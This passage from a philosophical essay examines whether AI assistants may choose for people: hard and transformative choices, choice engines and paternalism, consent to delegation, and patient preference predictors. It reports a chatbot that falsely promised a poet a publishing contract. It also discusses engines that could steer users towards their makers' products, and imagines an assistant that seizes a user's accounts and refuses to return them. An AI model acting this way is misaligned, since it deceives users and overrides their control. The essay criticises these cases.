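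If one job is better, an assistant that recommends it may replace Ruth's judgement with a correct one. But if the jobs are on a par, there is no correct judgement that one is better, and all that remains is for Ruth to resolve to take one. If the assistant's recommendation settles the matter, it replaces her will in the strict sense, and no one can defend the system by saying that it chose better than she would have.

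Ruth may not notice any of this. In Villiger's example, someone for whom tennis and football are on a par commits to tennis. She then chooses tennis every time, as would someone who had always preferred it. A system that learns from her behaviour can hardly distinguish the two cases, so it may present a hard choice as an easy one. Villiger thinks this is most likely to matter in life-altering choices such as careers, where fundamental values conflict.

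An assistant can still help. Villiger imagines someone choosing between becoming a physician and a philosopher. Talking with the assistant might lead her to decide that she wants to be a person who takes responsibility for others' well-being. Or she might find a reason in the assistant's text, such as pursuing truth whether or not it is useful, and make it her own. One could object that the assistant would then be the author of her decision. Villiger replies that a reason becomes hers when she recognises and endorses it. If she chose an option merely because ChatGPT recommended it, her choice would not be grounded in her own reasons.

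That seems right in principle, since people also adopt reasons from novels and friends, but the distinction is hard to see in practice. The bridge experiment by Krügel and colleagues suggested that a person may endorse a reason only after the verdict has persuaded her.

Even an assistant that recommends nothing may influence a person. The 2026 study *Deflecting the Value Compass* examined conversations in which a language model sets out both sides and leaves the choice to the person. Participants read other people's real dilemmas, wrote advice on them and completed a questionnaire about their own values. A control group read fixed considerations generated by the same models but couldn't reply to them. Conversation temporarily shifted participants' priorities towards values with a personal focus. They were advising strangers, so their own decisions might have been more stable. But if Ruth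 resigned during such a shift, she would still have given up her job after the shift had passed.

### Four explanations of the same difficulty

Villiger lists three explanations besides parity for why Ruth can't rank the jobs, and they differ in what an adviser could know.

| Explanation | What is true of the two jobs | Could an adviser know that one is better? |
|---|---|---|
| Ignorance | one is better, or they are equal, but Ruth can't tell which | yes, if one is |
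| Vagueness | "better for Ruth" isn't precise enough to rank them | no, unless someone makes it more precise |
| Incomparability | nobody can compare the values involved | no |
| Parity | they are comparable, but neither better nor equal | no |

Wang (2025), in *AI Agents and Hard Choices*, uses a case much like Ruth's to argue that ignorance doesn't explain why such choices are hard. A student of Jean-Paul Sartre had to choose between joining the Free French forces and staying with his elderly mother. Wang thinks the choice would have remained hard even if the student had known exactly how much he would contribute to the war and how miserable his mother would be. This shows that a choice can be hard even when no facts about the outcomes are missing. But one option may still have been better, and the student may not have been able to tell how to weigh the two. In that case an AI system might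 know the answer, but it is unclear how anyone could check it.

Vagueness is a more serious rival. Some people are neither clearly tall nor clearly not tall, and an extra millimetre wouldn't change that. "Better for Ruth" may be vague in the same way, which would explain why £500 makes no difference. Elson (2014), in *Heaps and Chains*, argues that one of Chang's main arguments for parity depends on vagueness. Applied to Ruth, the argument starts with a terrible job in the other city, clearly worse than her present one, and improves it in tiny steps until it matches the real offer. Since no tiny step could turn a comparable job into an incomparable one, the real offer must be comparable too. Elson calls this a sorites, the kind of argument that starts with a heap of sand and removes one grain at a time to prove that a single grain is still a heap.

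Chang argues against the vagueness view. We may make a vague concept more precise in any way we like, even by tossing a coin, but she thinks we may not settle a hard choice that way.

Chang (2012) makes a similar objection to incomparability in *Are Hard Choices Cases of Incomparability?*, arguing that a justified choice requires some comparison between the options. If hard choices were cases of incomparability, people would be badly mistaken about what they are doing when they deliberate.

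The argument about AI systems doesn't require choosing between these three views. If Ruth's idea of a good life is too vague to rank the jobs, someone has to make it more precise, and she has the best claim to do so. If her values are incomparable, the assistant can't compare them either. There is a correct ranking for the assistant to find only if the ignorance view is right.

### Would a coin do as well?

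If no option is better, an assistant that picks one at random can't pick wrongly. Villiger accepts that someone who only wants to drift could use an AI system like a coin toss. Chang is stricter, holding that the relation between the options in a hard choice never permits a coin toss, although an outside reason such as lack of time might.

Wang takes a more moderate view. Choosing between a holiday in Lisbon and one in Barcelona can be hard in the technical sense, because one is cheaper and the other has Gaudí's architecture. Tossing a coin seems appropriate there, but it seems wrong for Sartre's student. Tech Policy Press' *Should we leave it to AI to make our hard choices* holds that whether to delegate depends on the structure of the choice and the values at stake, rather than on how much is at stake. But the holiday and the student's choice have the same structure, so structure can't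 explain the difference. More plausibly, a coin seems wrong for the student because he is also deciding what kind of son and citizen to be.

An AI system is also a poor substitute for a coin toss. Ruth knows that a coin has no information about her, so if it sends her to the new city, she won't believe that the new job was better. If an assistant recommends the move and gives reasons, she may believe it was. If the assistant favored the same kind of option for everyone whose options were on a par, its developer would affect where many people live without giving any of them bad advice.

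### When the choice changes the person

In other choices, a person can't know beforehand what an option would be like. The philosopher L. A. Paul calls these transformative choices, and a standard example is whether to have a first child. Villiger explains that having a child can change a person in two ways. It teaches her what being a parent is like, which Paul thinks she can't learn otherwise. It may also change what she values, so that someone who loved parties comes to prefer evenings at home.

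This is a problem for the usual method of rational choice, in which a person multiplies the value of each possible outcome by its probability and adds up the results. An assistant might help Ruth estimate the probability that a pregnancy goes well. But she would also need to know how valuable being a parent would be to her, and according to Paul she can't know that yet.

A natural suggestion is to ask people who have already had children, or let an AI system analyse data about them. Villiger gives several reasons why this doesn't close the gap:

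- **The scales don't match.** Suppose a parent gives parenthood a utility of 80. This tells Ruth nothing unless she can match at least two points on the parent's scale with points on hers, just as she couldn't read an unfamiliar thermometer without two known temperatures. Verbal ratings such as "rather liked" are easier to collect, but people may mean different things by them.
- **Choices reveal little.** People who had children didn't know what it would be like either, so their decisions don't show which option was better for them.
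- **The values are not hers.** Data about similar people concern parenthood, but they describe those people's values. Her own messages and baby videos reveal some of her values, but not how she would value being a parent.

Even perfect predictions would not settle how much weight a person should give to the values she would acquire by making a choice. Suppose that, on a common scale, Ruth values a life without children at 60, both now and later. Life as a parent would be worth 40 by her present values, but 90 by the values she would acquire as a parent. If *w* is the weight she gives to her future values, parenthood is worth 40(1 − *w*) + 90*w*, or 40 + 50*w*. This exceeds 60 only if *w* is greater than 0.4. Data about parents cannot determine what *w* should be, because that depends on which of her selves should count, and how much.

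Villiger concludes that if the values of a person's options don't determine the rational choice without AI, adding AI won't change that. But the data could still matter to Ruth's decision. If ninety out of a hundred women with her temperament and doubts regretted having children, she would have a good reason to hesitate, even though none of them is her. The man with the bad knee also relies on other patients' reports of a pain he has never felt.

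In *Transformative Choices*, Chang doubts that Paul's cases pose a special problem. She distinguishes choices that lead to a transforming event, such as parenthood, from those in which choosing itself transforms the person. She argues that the first kind creates no difficulty for standard theories of rational choice. If she is right, good data could help Ruth with parenthood much as they help with other uncertain prospects, though they couldn't commit her to becoming a parent.

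### The appearance of a big decision

Edna Ullmann-Margalit, another philosopher, was interested in how people enter the lives they end up living. She used "opting" for a decision that transforms a person, can't be undone, and leaves her aware of the life she didn't take. Ji (2026), in *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions*, contrasts this with two other ways into a new life. In converting, pressure moves a person into new values without a real choice. In drifting, she takes small steps without seeing that they commit her to a path. (For Chang, by contrast, someone who drifts does choose intentionally.)

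Ji argues that AI systems can make converting or drifting look like opting. Ruth's assistant might suggest that she update her CV, then talk to a recruiter, then look at flats in the other city. She agrees each time. When the offer arrives with a "92% match", accepting it feels like the decision, but by then she may no longer see staying as a real possibility. The score also makes an open question look like an ordinary forecast. It may predict whether she will perform well in the job, but not whether she will be glad to have become someone who left.

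Ji is concerned about people's capacity to form, question and revise their aims, which they develop with the help of families, teachers, institutions and chances to experiment. An assistant that quickly turns a vague wish into a plan may leave them less room to develop this capacity. The danger is greatest for people with few other advisers and little money to recover from a mistake.

Ji opens with a security guard in Guangdong who wrote poetry. A chatbot praised his poems for months, then claimed to have negotiated a publishing contract with a 100,000-yuan advance and told him where to meet an agent. When no meeting took place, he printed more than five hundred pages of the conversation and took a train to the company's office in Hangzhou to ask for an explanation.

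The example is mainly a case of false information. Ji's other example, a student who chooses computer science just as AI reduces the demand for junior programmers, could have happened with a human careers adviser. Ji's argument is philosophical, and he or she doesn't measure whether assistants weaken anyone's capacity to choose. Ji also accepts that other people always influence our aims, so we would still need to ask something like Xu and colleagues' question of whether Ruth could have disagreed.

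Ji proposes that systems admit what they can't predict, adapt to people's actual circumstances, and help repair the loss when a recommended path fails. Such help might include keeping a record of the assumptions behind a recommendation and giving people a second chance at options they gave up. Ruth could use such a record to see when the option of staying dropped out of the conversation, but it couldn't give her back two years with her father.

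### Could a machine recognise a hard choice?

Chang wants to change how machines make choices for people rather than forbid them from doing so. She calls such a ban unfortunate, because no government could enforce it worldwide and such machines already exist. The Dartmouth's *Oxford professor Ruth Chang discusses AI and human values* (2024) reports her argument that present systems can only rank one option as better than, worse than or equal to another. Her "parity model" adds a fourth result, in which the machine leaves the decision to a human. Oxford Faculty of Law's *The Parity Model* reports that a British public grant for AI safety supports the project.

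Wang explains why many current systems can't recognise a hard choice. These systems give each objective a weight, add up the scores and pick the highest total, so they always rank one option as better than, worse than or equal to another. Some systems instead list every option that can't be improved in one respect without a loss in another, but such a list may include options that a person could easily rank. A chatbot can write "this is a hard choice", but Wang regards this as predicting what people would say rather than weighing the options.

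Wang suggests combining several scoring models with slightly different but reasonable weights. If every model ranks the same option first, the system chooses it. Otherwise, it reports a hard choice. Suppose the new job scores 8 for work and 4 for closeness to Ruth's father, and her present job scores 4 and 8. A £500 rise lifts the new job's score for work to 8.2.

| Weight on work | Present job | New job | New job with £500 more |
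|---|---|---|---|
| 45% | 6.20 | 5.80 | 5.89 |
| 50% | 6.00 | 6.00 | 6.10 |
| 55% | 5.80 | 6.20 | 6.31 |

A system that used only the middle row would rate the jobs equal, then recommend that Ruth move for an extra £500. The combined system classifies the choice as hard both times, as it should under the small-improvement argument. Wang proposes this as a concept and has not tested it.

Recognising a hard choice is easier than resolving one. Wang thinks current systems could only pick arbitrarily, because they lack the autonomy to revise their own objectives through deliberation. Laitinen and Sahlgren (2023) likewise deny that fully autonomous robots can exercise the power Chang describes. But even if a machine could commit itself to an option, Ruth would still have to make her own commitment.

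Handing every hard choice back to a person has drawbacks. As Wang points out, a self-driving car can't stop to consult its passenger whenever safety conflicts with speed. This is less of a problem for a personal decision like Ruth's, since she has until Friday. The greater difficulty is deciding which weights are reasonable, because whoever sets that range determines which decisions come back to her. If the models had used weights between 52% and 55%, they would all have recommended going, and she would never have learned that the choice was hard.

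## May a person choose to let an AI system choose?

A rule that gave every difficult decision back to Ruth would include some she doesn't want to make. She may be tired, bored by pensions, or sure that somebody else would choose better. In *Choosing Not to Choose* (2014), Sunstein, a legal scholar who co-wrote *Nudge*, argues that an institution may be acting paternalistically when it requires people to choose when they would rather not, which he calls choice-requiring paternalism.

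Suppose a law forbade AI assistants to pick people's pension funds because people ought to think about their own old age. Ruth has decided to let her assistant pick. The law meets all three conditions for paternalism: it interferes with her decision, she hasn't agreed to it, and its only justification is her own good. Delegating was itself a decision, which the legislators have replaced with their own.

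Aiming the ban at developers wouldn't avoid this objection, because the ban would still be protecting Ruth from herself. A ban with a different purpose would avoid it. If an assistant sent its users to whichever fund paid its maker, lawmakers could forbid that as a kind of fraud without deciding how much thought Ruth should give to her pension.

On Sunstein's account, whether to choose or delegate depends largely on the cost of deciding and the cost of mistakes. Suppose that picking a fund herself would cost Ruth £200 in time and worry, and she could expect to lose £300 through mistakes. If she delegated to the assistant, she would spend £20 worth of effort on checking and expect to lose £400. Choosing would cost her £500 in all and delegating £420, so she does better to delegate even though the assistant chooses worse than she does. Sunstein also counts the value of learning and of developing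 one's own preferences. If that were worth more than £80 to Ruth, she should choose for herself.

The benefits and burdens of choosing for oneself differ from person to person. An accountant might enjoy comparing funds, while someone with a new baby might pay a lot to avoid it. Whoever writes a general ban on letting AI systems choose can at best know how these balance out for the average person.

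### How a choice engine works

Sunstein's later work is about systems that could take on such decisions. *Brave New World?* starts from the problem with treating everyone alike. Graphic warnings on sugary drinks lead people without self-control problems to drink less, but have a much smaller effect on the people who need them. In one large sample, the average person would have paid about a dollar not to see the warnings. A personalised system could avoid showing the warnings to people without self-control problems.

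A choice engine works roughly like this:

1. It collects information. A laptop buyer might say that she wants to pay less than $1,200 and needs eight hours of battery life. An employer's engine might use what the firm already knows about its staff.
2. It infers what would suit the person. A simple engine relies on what similar people prefer, while a more ambitious one estimates what she would choose if she had full information and no biases.
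3. It corrects for likely mistakes, such as caring too little about future costs.
4. It recommends or preselects. The buyer may see three options labelled Good, Better and Best, or a single one labelled "Best For You". The employer may enrol each worker in a pension plan automatically.
5. It leaves some way of choosing differently.

An engine could, for example, correct car buyers' tendency to undervalue fuel savings by counting those savings in full. Sunstein cites research by Gillingham and colleagues in which buyers treated a dollar of future fuel costs like only 16 to 39 cents on the price of the car. They acted as if a car that would save $1,000 in fuel would save only $160 to $390.

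Paternalistic engines differ in how much choice they leave the user. A moderately paternalistic engine adds obstacles, such as extra clicks or the question "Are you sure you want to?", to choices it rates as bad. A highly paternalistic one forbids those choices or makes them extremely difficult. Sunstein doesn't describe mildly paternalistic engines in detail, but one that offers a recommendation or default people can easily reject would presumably count.

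The correction is the step most open to dispute. Sunstein recognises that a buyer who ignores fuel costs may be short-sighted, or may care more about safety or performance. Her purchase alone doesn't show which. He also accepts that calling her short-sighted assumes both that she will be the same person in ten years and that her well-being then should count in her decision now.

### The claim that such engines are liberal

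*Liberal AI* (Sunstein, 2026) connects choice engines with Mill and the economist Friedrich Hayek, who defended freedom of choice partly because people know things about their own lives that outsiders don't. Sunstein claims that choice engines can preserve autonomy, respect dignity and correct mistakes at the same time. Ruth keeps the choice if she can reject the recommended fund, and she chooses with better information if the engine tells her what each fund charges. Banning the engine would take away this help without giving her any new options.

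Banning delegation in the name of autonomy is also somewhat odd. Sunstein's *Paternalism after behavioral economics* (2026) distinguishes coercive paternalists, who favour mandates and bans; libertarian paternalists, who favour nudges that leave people free to do otherwise; and antipaternalists, who reject both conclusions. A choice engine that is easy to opt out of is a form of libertarian paternalism, while forbidding Ruth, for her own good, to use it would be coercive paternalism.

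Sunstein concedes several risks. An engine might have human biases, or new ones that nobody can anticipate. Its designers might be ignorant or self-interested, so a pension engine could enrol people in plans with high fees or poor returns. An engine might also deceive or manipulate its users. He thinks the law needs to guard against these dangers, and says that illiberal AI already exists.

We also cannot assume that a well-meant AI system corrects bias. The Behavioural Insights Team's *How does LLM use affect decision-making?* (2025) reports a trial in which 3,793 adults in Britain and the United States worked through four scenarios, each built around a known bias. One was the sunk-cost effect, in which people carry on with something because they have already paid for it. Participants had no AI, advice they could click for, advice shown automatically, or advice that encouraged them to reflect.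 AI reduced bias in some cases, depending on its design and on the bias. A developer who claims that a system corrects people's errors should therefore have to test that system on each error it is supposed to correct.

### What people might stop learning

Koralus (2025), in *The Philosophic Turn for AI Agents*, accepts much of the case for AI help with decisions. He thinks modern life gives people more decisions than they can handle, and without AI they may become ineffective. But he fears that steering people on the scale AI makes possible would give them "autocomplete for life", in which their priorities no longer come from them.

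Defenders of nudging often say that it is inevitable, because every choice must be framed somehow. A pension form, for example, must make either joining or not joining the default, or else force people to answer. Koralus replies that many old cities grew up without a planner, and that calling their layout "urban planning" wouldn't make planning inevitable. Similarly, a choice can have a setting that nobody designed to steer people. He adds that strong framing effects are hard to find, and cites an analysis that, after correcting for publication bias, found no evidence that nudging works. But this also weakens the objection to nudging, since nudges that don't work can't do much damage to autonomy. An AI system that adapts to each person might be more effective.

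His main worry concerns what he calls decentralised adaptive learning, in which markets and science improve because many people try different things and adjust to the results, with nobody in charge. Pensions show what can go wrong without it. For much of the twentieth century, many employees could expect a pension based on their final salary, so it was sensible to take what the employer offered without much thought. When pensions changed, the same habit served people badly. An engine that puts everyone in index funds may suit today's conditions but leave people less able to notice when those conditions change.

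Such errors are also harder to discuss in public if every user gets different advice. Koralus expects a general notice that an assistant "may contain nudges in the public interest" to be about as useful as a cookie banner. He also asks who would buy an agent that showed them gruesome health warnings they disliked. He infers that such personalised nudges make sense only if someone other than the user controls the system. That inference seems hasty, because people do pay for apps that lock them out of their own phones. But they chose the restriction themselves, so their case supports delegation more than steering by officials.

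### Agents that ask questions

Koralus instead wants AI agents to behave like a good philosophy tutor, who makes sure that a student has faced the important questions but doesn't try to win her over to a view. The aim is what he calls erotetic (question-based) equilibrium. A judgement is in equilibrium if the person would keep it whichever relevant questions she considered.

In his example, a hurried man usually orders fish and vegetables from a good restaurant nearby, and would choose the same if he thought about it longer. Then the delivery app displays a large banner about what is most popular today. He orders that instead for fear of missing out, a reason he would reject on reflection. The banner has moved him away from a judgement he could stand by, though it has removed none of his options. A question can move a person towards such a judgement. An agent might ask Ruth whether she would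 still want the new job if her father fell ill next winter. If that changes her mind, the change is her own, even though the question came from a machine.

Koralus also wants users to own and control their agents, keep their conversations private, and be able to choose among competing systems. These requirements would reduce the power of any one company over its users' decisions.

But someone still has to select the questions. An agent that asked Ruth ten questions about her father and none about her career could steer her as effectively as any recommendation, and Koralus grants that a tutor's own view guides which questions the student explores. He also hasn't tested his proposed design. And if the law allowed only agents of this kind, it would require Ruth to choose, and Sunstein's argument was about that kind of requirement.

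### Powerful but less free

The Cosmos Institute, which funds and trains people who build AI, has published *Brave New Nudge*, Brendan McCord's reply to *Liberal AI*. The essay mostly sets aside the risk that choice engines will fail and argues that their greatest danger is that they work. It distinguishes agency, the ability to get what one wants, from autonomy, setting the standards by which one decides what to want. An engine can increase agency while reducing autonomy, and the essay objects that Sunstein measures only agency.

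The strongest part of the objection concerns who defines the unbiased chooser. Suppose Ruth spends so much on trains to see her father that she saves almost nothing. An engine might classify this as excessive concern for the present, or as a considered decision to put her father first. Whichever classification it uses becomes the standard for correcting her. Her later preferences will then depend partly on choices the engine helped her make, until her preferences and its recommendations match. The Cosmos Institute calls this "constitutional drift".

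It also describes a feedback loop. The better the engine performs, the more reason Ruth has to defer to it. Deferring leaves her with less practice, which makes the engine look better still. This adds a mechanism to Mill's point about exercising one's faculties. It also means that years of trusting a good engine would leave her badly placed to notice when it turned bad.

As evidence, the essay cites a study by Bastani and colleagues in which high-school students who practiced with ChatGPT scored 48% higher on the practice work but 17% lower on exams they took without it. That is worrying in a school, where the point of practice is to learn. But the study doesn't show that someone who lets an AI system choose her car becomes a worse judge of her friendships.

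### What each side would have to show

Sunstein's case needs independent evidence that an engine's model of an unbiased Ruth is accurate. Researchers could record the engine's recommendations without showing them to anyone, then give people full information and plenty of time, and see whether they chose the same things. His case also needs people to reject recommendations that don't suit them, because the right to opt out protects them only if they use it.

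The critics would have to show that delegating some decisions makes people worse at making others, even when they are free to stop delegating. If the feedback loop is real, people who have used an engine for years should be less likely to notice a recommendation that is wrong for them than they were when they began. Koralus would also need evidence that communities whose members rely on such engines try fewer options, and that agents that ask questions do better.

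Neither critic calls for a ban. Even if they could show all this, the loss of Ruth's own abilities would be a poor reason for one, because a ban on that ground would be paternalistic. The argument about dispersed learning instead concerns harm to other people, who lose what they might have learned from her choices. But one person's delegation makes almost no difference to what a society learns, so this argument supports rules for large providers, such as rules to keep one engine from dominating a market, much better than it supports rules about what Ruth may ask for.

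### What people say they want

In *Autonomy or Guidance*, Wiesenfeld and Nov asked laypeople about four designs for expert advice, using one scenario about health and one about finance. Two designs, "outcome efficacy" and "outcome expectancy", are named for results. The other two concern the person's agency. Under "complete agency" the adviser gives only information, and under "guided agency" it also gives a recommendation.

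Participants consistently rejected designs that restricted their autonomy. They preferred an AI system to give only information, but wanted a human expert to add a recommendation. The preference about human experts fits six earlier experiments with 3,867 people, reported in *Decisional autonomy undermines advisees' judgments of experts in medicine and in life* (Kassirer, Levine and Gaertig, 2020), in which people judged human advisers less competent and less helpful when the advisers left the decision to them. The reluctance about machines also fits earlier work, *Choosing Not to Choose*. Most people, though not all, rejected "predictive shopping", which relies on data about their past choices, in favour of choosing actively, according to an abstract reprinted by The Living Library.

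What people say they want from an imagined adviser may not predict what they do. Users of a real chatbot gave above-average ratings to conversations in which it risked taking over their choices. People may want only the facts when they think about AI in general, but want a verdict when they are upset.

The preferences of a majority can't determine what everyone else may choose, though. If most people want only information from an AI system, that is a good reason to make information the default, but not to refuse a recommendation to someone who asks for one.

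### When consent is enough

Ruth's consent seems to make it legitimate for an AI system to decide for her if the consent is informed and limited in scope, if she can revoke it in practice, and if she remains able to decide for herself.

To be informed, Ruth needs to know roughly what the system will decide, by what criteria, and who profits, but not how it works. Unless she knows these things, she has agreed to something other than what she gets. The mandate also needs limits, because nobody can foresee what an unlimited one will cover.

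Even if the system and its provider let Ruth revoke the authority, she may no longer be able to decide for herself. She might be able to cancel a service with one click but have no idea, after fifteen years, what to do next. Airline pilots are in a better position. According to Cosmos Institute's *Is algorithmic mediation always bad for autonomy?*, autopilot doesn't wholly degrade their abilities, because they still know how to fly and exercise autonomy in overseeing the system.

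If Ruth reads a short summary and tells an AI assistant to manage her pension, all four conditions are easy to meet. She can change her mind, and a human adviser could help her take over. But if her employer enrols her automatically and she never opens the letter, she hasn't delegated anything. The default may still be good for her, but it has to be justified by her welfare, because she never consented to it.

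Revoking also affects only the future. Suppose she puts £10,000 into a fund that grows by 5% a year before fees. After thirty years she would have about £43,200 with no fees, but about £32,400 if fees reduced the growth to 4%. Leaving the fund then wouldn't recover the difference. The harder it is to undo a decision, the more she needs to know before she hands it over.

A woman who once lost her savings to a caller posing as her bank installs a program that blocks suspicious calls. Hundreds of times a year, it decides to block a caller without asking her. The blocking is still clearly her own doing, because she knows what the program is for and it affects only her phone.

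Letting her switch the blocker off at once creates a difficulty, because a scammer who reaches her some other way can talk her into doing it. She might set it to turn off only a day after she asks. During that day, it follows her earlier instruction instead of her current one. Ulysses made a similar arrangement when he had his sailors tie him to the mast and ignore his pleas until they had passed the Sirens. Both restrictions seem legitimate because the person chose them to guard against a foreseeable lapse, and because they are narrow and brief. A list of blocked calls would also let her see whether the program had been blocking her doctor. The same program with the same settings would be paternalistic if her son had installed it secretly.

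Suppose a man lets his AI assistant make all his choices. Each morning he asks it what to wear, whom to see and how to answer his sister, and he follows all its advice. He can stop whenever he likes, and each request on its own looks like ordinary deference. But he has set no limits, so he can't know what he has agreed to. After some years he may also have no views of his own to check the advice against or use in its place.

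It doesn't follow that anyone may stop him. We let people take vows of obedience in religious orders, and those are much harder to give up than a chatbot. But Catholic orders require at least a year as a novice and then a period of temporary vows before permanent ones, so people have time to learn what they are promising. The man has had no such trial period. So "he asked for it" is a weak defence for the developer, who might reasonably have the assistant suggest a narrower arrangement, or sometimes ask what he thinks before it answers.

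### Free not to be free

In *On Liberty*, Mill discusses the extreme case, in which someone sells himself into slavery. He thinks such a contract should have no force, because the principle of freedom cannot require that a person be "free not to be free". We normally leave people's voluntary choices alone out of regard for their liberty. But a man who sells himself gives up all later use of his liberty in one act, which defeats the purpose of leaving him alone.

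Declining to enforce a contract is different from forbidding someone to act on it. The man could still serve his would-be master every day of his life, but the master would have no right to drag him back if he left. Refusing to enforce the contract is therefore less of an exception to Mill's opposition to paternalism than it can seem, even though the man may want the contract and benefit from the price.

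The man who asks about everything is not a slave, because he isn't bound by what he asked yesterday. The equivalent of Mill's contract, in which a person sells himself into slavery, would be an assistant that accepted the instruction "never let me overrule you again", took control of his bank account and post, and refused to give them back. This would be illegitimate even if he had been fully informed when he agreed to it. Developers shouldn't build such an assistant, and courts shouldn't uphold the instruction.

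Mill adds that his reasons apply far more widely than to slavery, but that ordinary life constantly requires people to accept particular limits on their freedom. Many arrangements fall between a day's delay on a call blocker and a permanent surrender, and these are harder to judge. Gamstop, a British scheme, lets gamblers bar themselves from licensed betting sites for up to five years and does not lift the bar early. Five years is a long time, but the restriction covers only gambling. A five-year commitment would be much harder to defend if it gave an assistant control over where a person lived and whom they saw.

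## Can an AI system that has learned a person's values decide for them?

Ruth can tell an assistant which decisions she wants to hand over, but an unconscious patient can't, and somebody still has to decide for him. Suppose Ruth's father has a severe stroke. A feeding tube would keep him alive, probably with little speech or movement, and his doctors ask Ruth whether he would want it. Funer and Hempeler (2026), in *From inferring preferences to enabling choice*, report that when a key medical decision is needed, between a quarter and a third of adults in hospital lack the capacity to make it.

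### Deciding for someone who can't

Ruth can apply either of two standards from medical ethics. Under substituted judgement, she decides as her father would have decided if he were able. Under the best-interests standard, she chooses what would benefit him most, judged by what a reasonable person would prefer in his position. The two can lead to different decisions if, for example, her father hated depending on others so much that he would have refused a tube most people would accept.

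Funer and Hempeler describe a widely accepted order for such decisions. Ruth should first follow any wishes her father expressed beforehand, ideally in an advance directive, a document saying how others should decide about his treatment. If he left none, she should use substituted judgement, working from his values and past choices. She should decide by his best interests only if nobody knows what he valued. She will often have little guidance, because many people never write a directive and many directives are too vague to settle the case.

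*Paediatric Preference Prediction* splits substituted judgement into a question about what the patient would have chosen and a moral claim that we ought to do what he would have chosen. An AI system might help answer the question, but its accuracy can't show that the moral claim is true.

Relatives often answer the question wrongly. In 2006, Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler reviewed studies in which people said what treatment they would want in imagined situations and their relatives tried to predict the answers. The relatives were wrong about a third of the time. *Surrogate Perspectives on Patient Preference Predictors* puts their accuracy between 54% and 68%, where guessing would give 50%. Even at the top of that range, a relative gets only 18 more questions in a hundred right than a coin would. (*Artificial intelligence and medical futility* calls relatives no more reliable than chance,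 which these figures don't support.)

### Predicting what a patient would want

In 2014, Rid and Wendler proposed a Patient Preference Predictor to improve on this. Researchers would survey many people about their circumstances, their values and the treatments they would want. A statistical model would then use the answers of similar people to estimate what a patient would probably choose. Rid and Wendler considered three roles for the estimate. In Ruth's case, it could inform her discussion with the doctors, determine her father's treatment unless she objected, or determine it unless there was a compelling reason to think the estimate contradicted his values, which would in effect leave most cases to the model.

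*Machine Learning-Based Patient Preference Prediction* (2025) presented the first working version based on machine learning. It used data on 1,811 people in Switzerland to predict whether they would want resuscitation if their heart and breathing stopped. One model used only demographic facts, another used information likely to be in health records, and a third added details about the person's own preferences. The models were up to 70.6% accurate, and all three predicted people's answers better than their partners did.

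Whether that result is impressive depends on how many participants wanted resuscitation. If seven in ten did, a program that always answered "yes" would be right 70% of the time. The comparison with partners is more informative because it concerned the same people and the same question. But it covered only one question, and Ruth's father might accept a tube for two weeks but not for two years. *Patient preference predictors revisited* objects that such models ignore the setting, the timing and the patient's relationships.

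*P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary* reports that several writers also object to predicting from groups on moral grounds, because a decision about one man's treatment should reflect his own values, not those of people who share his age or race. For example, *Algorithmic Fairness in AI Surrogates for End-of-Life Decision-Making* (2025) notes that Black and Hispanic patients in the United States are less likely than white patients to have do-not-resuscitate orders, partly because of historical mistrust. A model that learned this pattern might take a man's race as evidence that he wants resuscitation, even though the pattern partly reflects how hospitals have treated other people.

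A personalised predictor is meant to avoid this. In *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction*, Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2026) defend their proposal to train a language model, which they call a "digital psychological twin", on a patient's emails, health records and interview answers. The model could also point to evidence. In their example, a man named John once wrote to a friend that he would never want to live on unable to communicate, as the friend's father did after a stroke. The model could cite this, and relatives could then consider whether John meant it.

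They had not yet finished and tested a detailed prototype, but they cite a study in which a language model built from interviews predicted a wide range of people's preferences and attitudes. It scored about 85%, approaching how consistently people repeat their own answers two weeks later. That is encouraging, but opinions about ordinary matters may be easier to predict than a decision about a feeding tube.

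Checking such predictions is hard. If Ruth's father dies, nobody can ask him whether the model was right, and if he recovers, the illness may have changed his mind. Earp and colleagues therefore suggest testing predictors mainly on people who still have capacity. This gives a fair comparison with relatives, but what people say while healthy may differ from what they want when ill. A review cited in *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* found that about 30% of patients changed their preferences about end-of-life care in unpredictable ways.

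Some critics also object that a predictor can't understand a patient's reasons. Earp and colleagues reply that if we want to respect a grandfather's autonomy, it helps to know whether he wants treatment, even if nobody knows why he does or doesn't. This reply is strong in a case like that of Ruth's father, because without the model's guess, Ruth would have to make her own.

### A prediction and an advance directive

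Funer and Hempeler would give an advance directive more authority than even a predictor that was right 95% of the time, for a reason they take from the philosophers Allen Buchanan and Dan Brock. A patient who signs a directive makes a choice, so the directive is more than evidence of what he would choose. Buchanan and Brock call a competent person's informed choice "an act of will, not the mere expression of a preference". If Ruth's father never signed a refusal of feeding tubes, a model's 95% confidence that he would have signed one doesn't mean he made that choice.

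The same distinction between will and judgement suggests a better use for predictors. Before people lose capacity, software could tell them what similar people choose, or draft a directive from their own messages for them to correct. The prediction would then help someone decide, whereas after the stroke it can only substitute for a decision he never made. But this works only if he thinks about the draft. If he signs it unread, as Ruth did with her letter of resignation, he has authorised the prediction without judging it. Funer and Hempeler themselves warn that such tools may nudge people towards particular values or treatments.

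### A ban on substitute decision-making

International law already contains an attempt to prohibit replacing one person's will with another's. Article 12 of the UN Convention on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities gives disabled people legal capacity on an equal basis with others, meaning the standing to hold rights and make legally recognised decisions. In its 2014 interpretation of the article, the committee that monitors the treaty called on states to abolish substitute decision-making.

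As corrected later, the UN Committee on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities' *General comment No. 1* (2014) defines substitute decision-making by three features. *Dementia, Treatment Decisions, and the UN Convention on the Rights of Persons With Disabilities* explains the last of them:

- The system removes a person's legal capacity, even for a single decision.
- Someone else can appoint the substitute, and can do so against the person's will.
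- The substitute decides by the person's supposed objective best interests instead of by her will and preferences.

The corrected text joins these with "or", so any one of them is enough.

The demand for abolition is a response to a long history of abuse. The United Nations comment says that guardianship and laws permitting forced treatment have discriminated against disabled people by denying them their legal capacity. In *Legal capacity, mental capacity and supported decision-making*, a report of a panel discussion, Oliver Lewis describes people who lost the right to refuse treatment, to vote and to keep their children, a condition called "civil death". Someone who has lost all these rights can hardly protect herself from a bad guardian, even if he is legally required to act for her good.

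The Committee wants "will and preferences" to replace best interests, so that the question is roughly what a person wants instead of what would be good for her. But *Best Interests in the Mental Capacity Act* points out that the comment doesn't define either phrase precisely. This matters when a person's wishes conflict. For example, a woman with dementia may want above all to stay in her own home but refuse to let in the carer who makes that possible.

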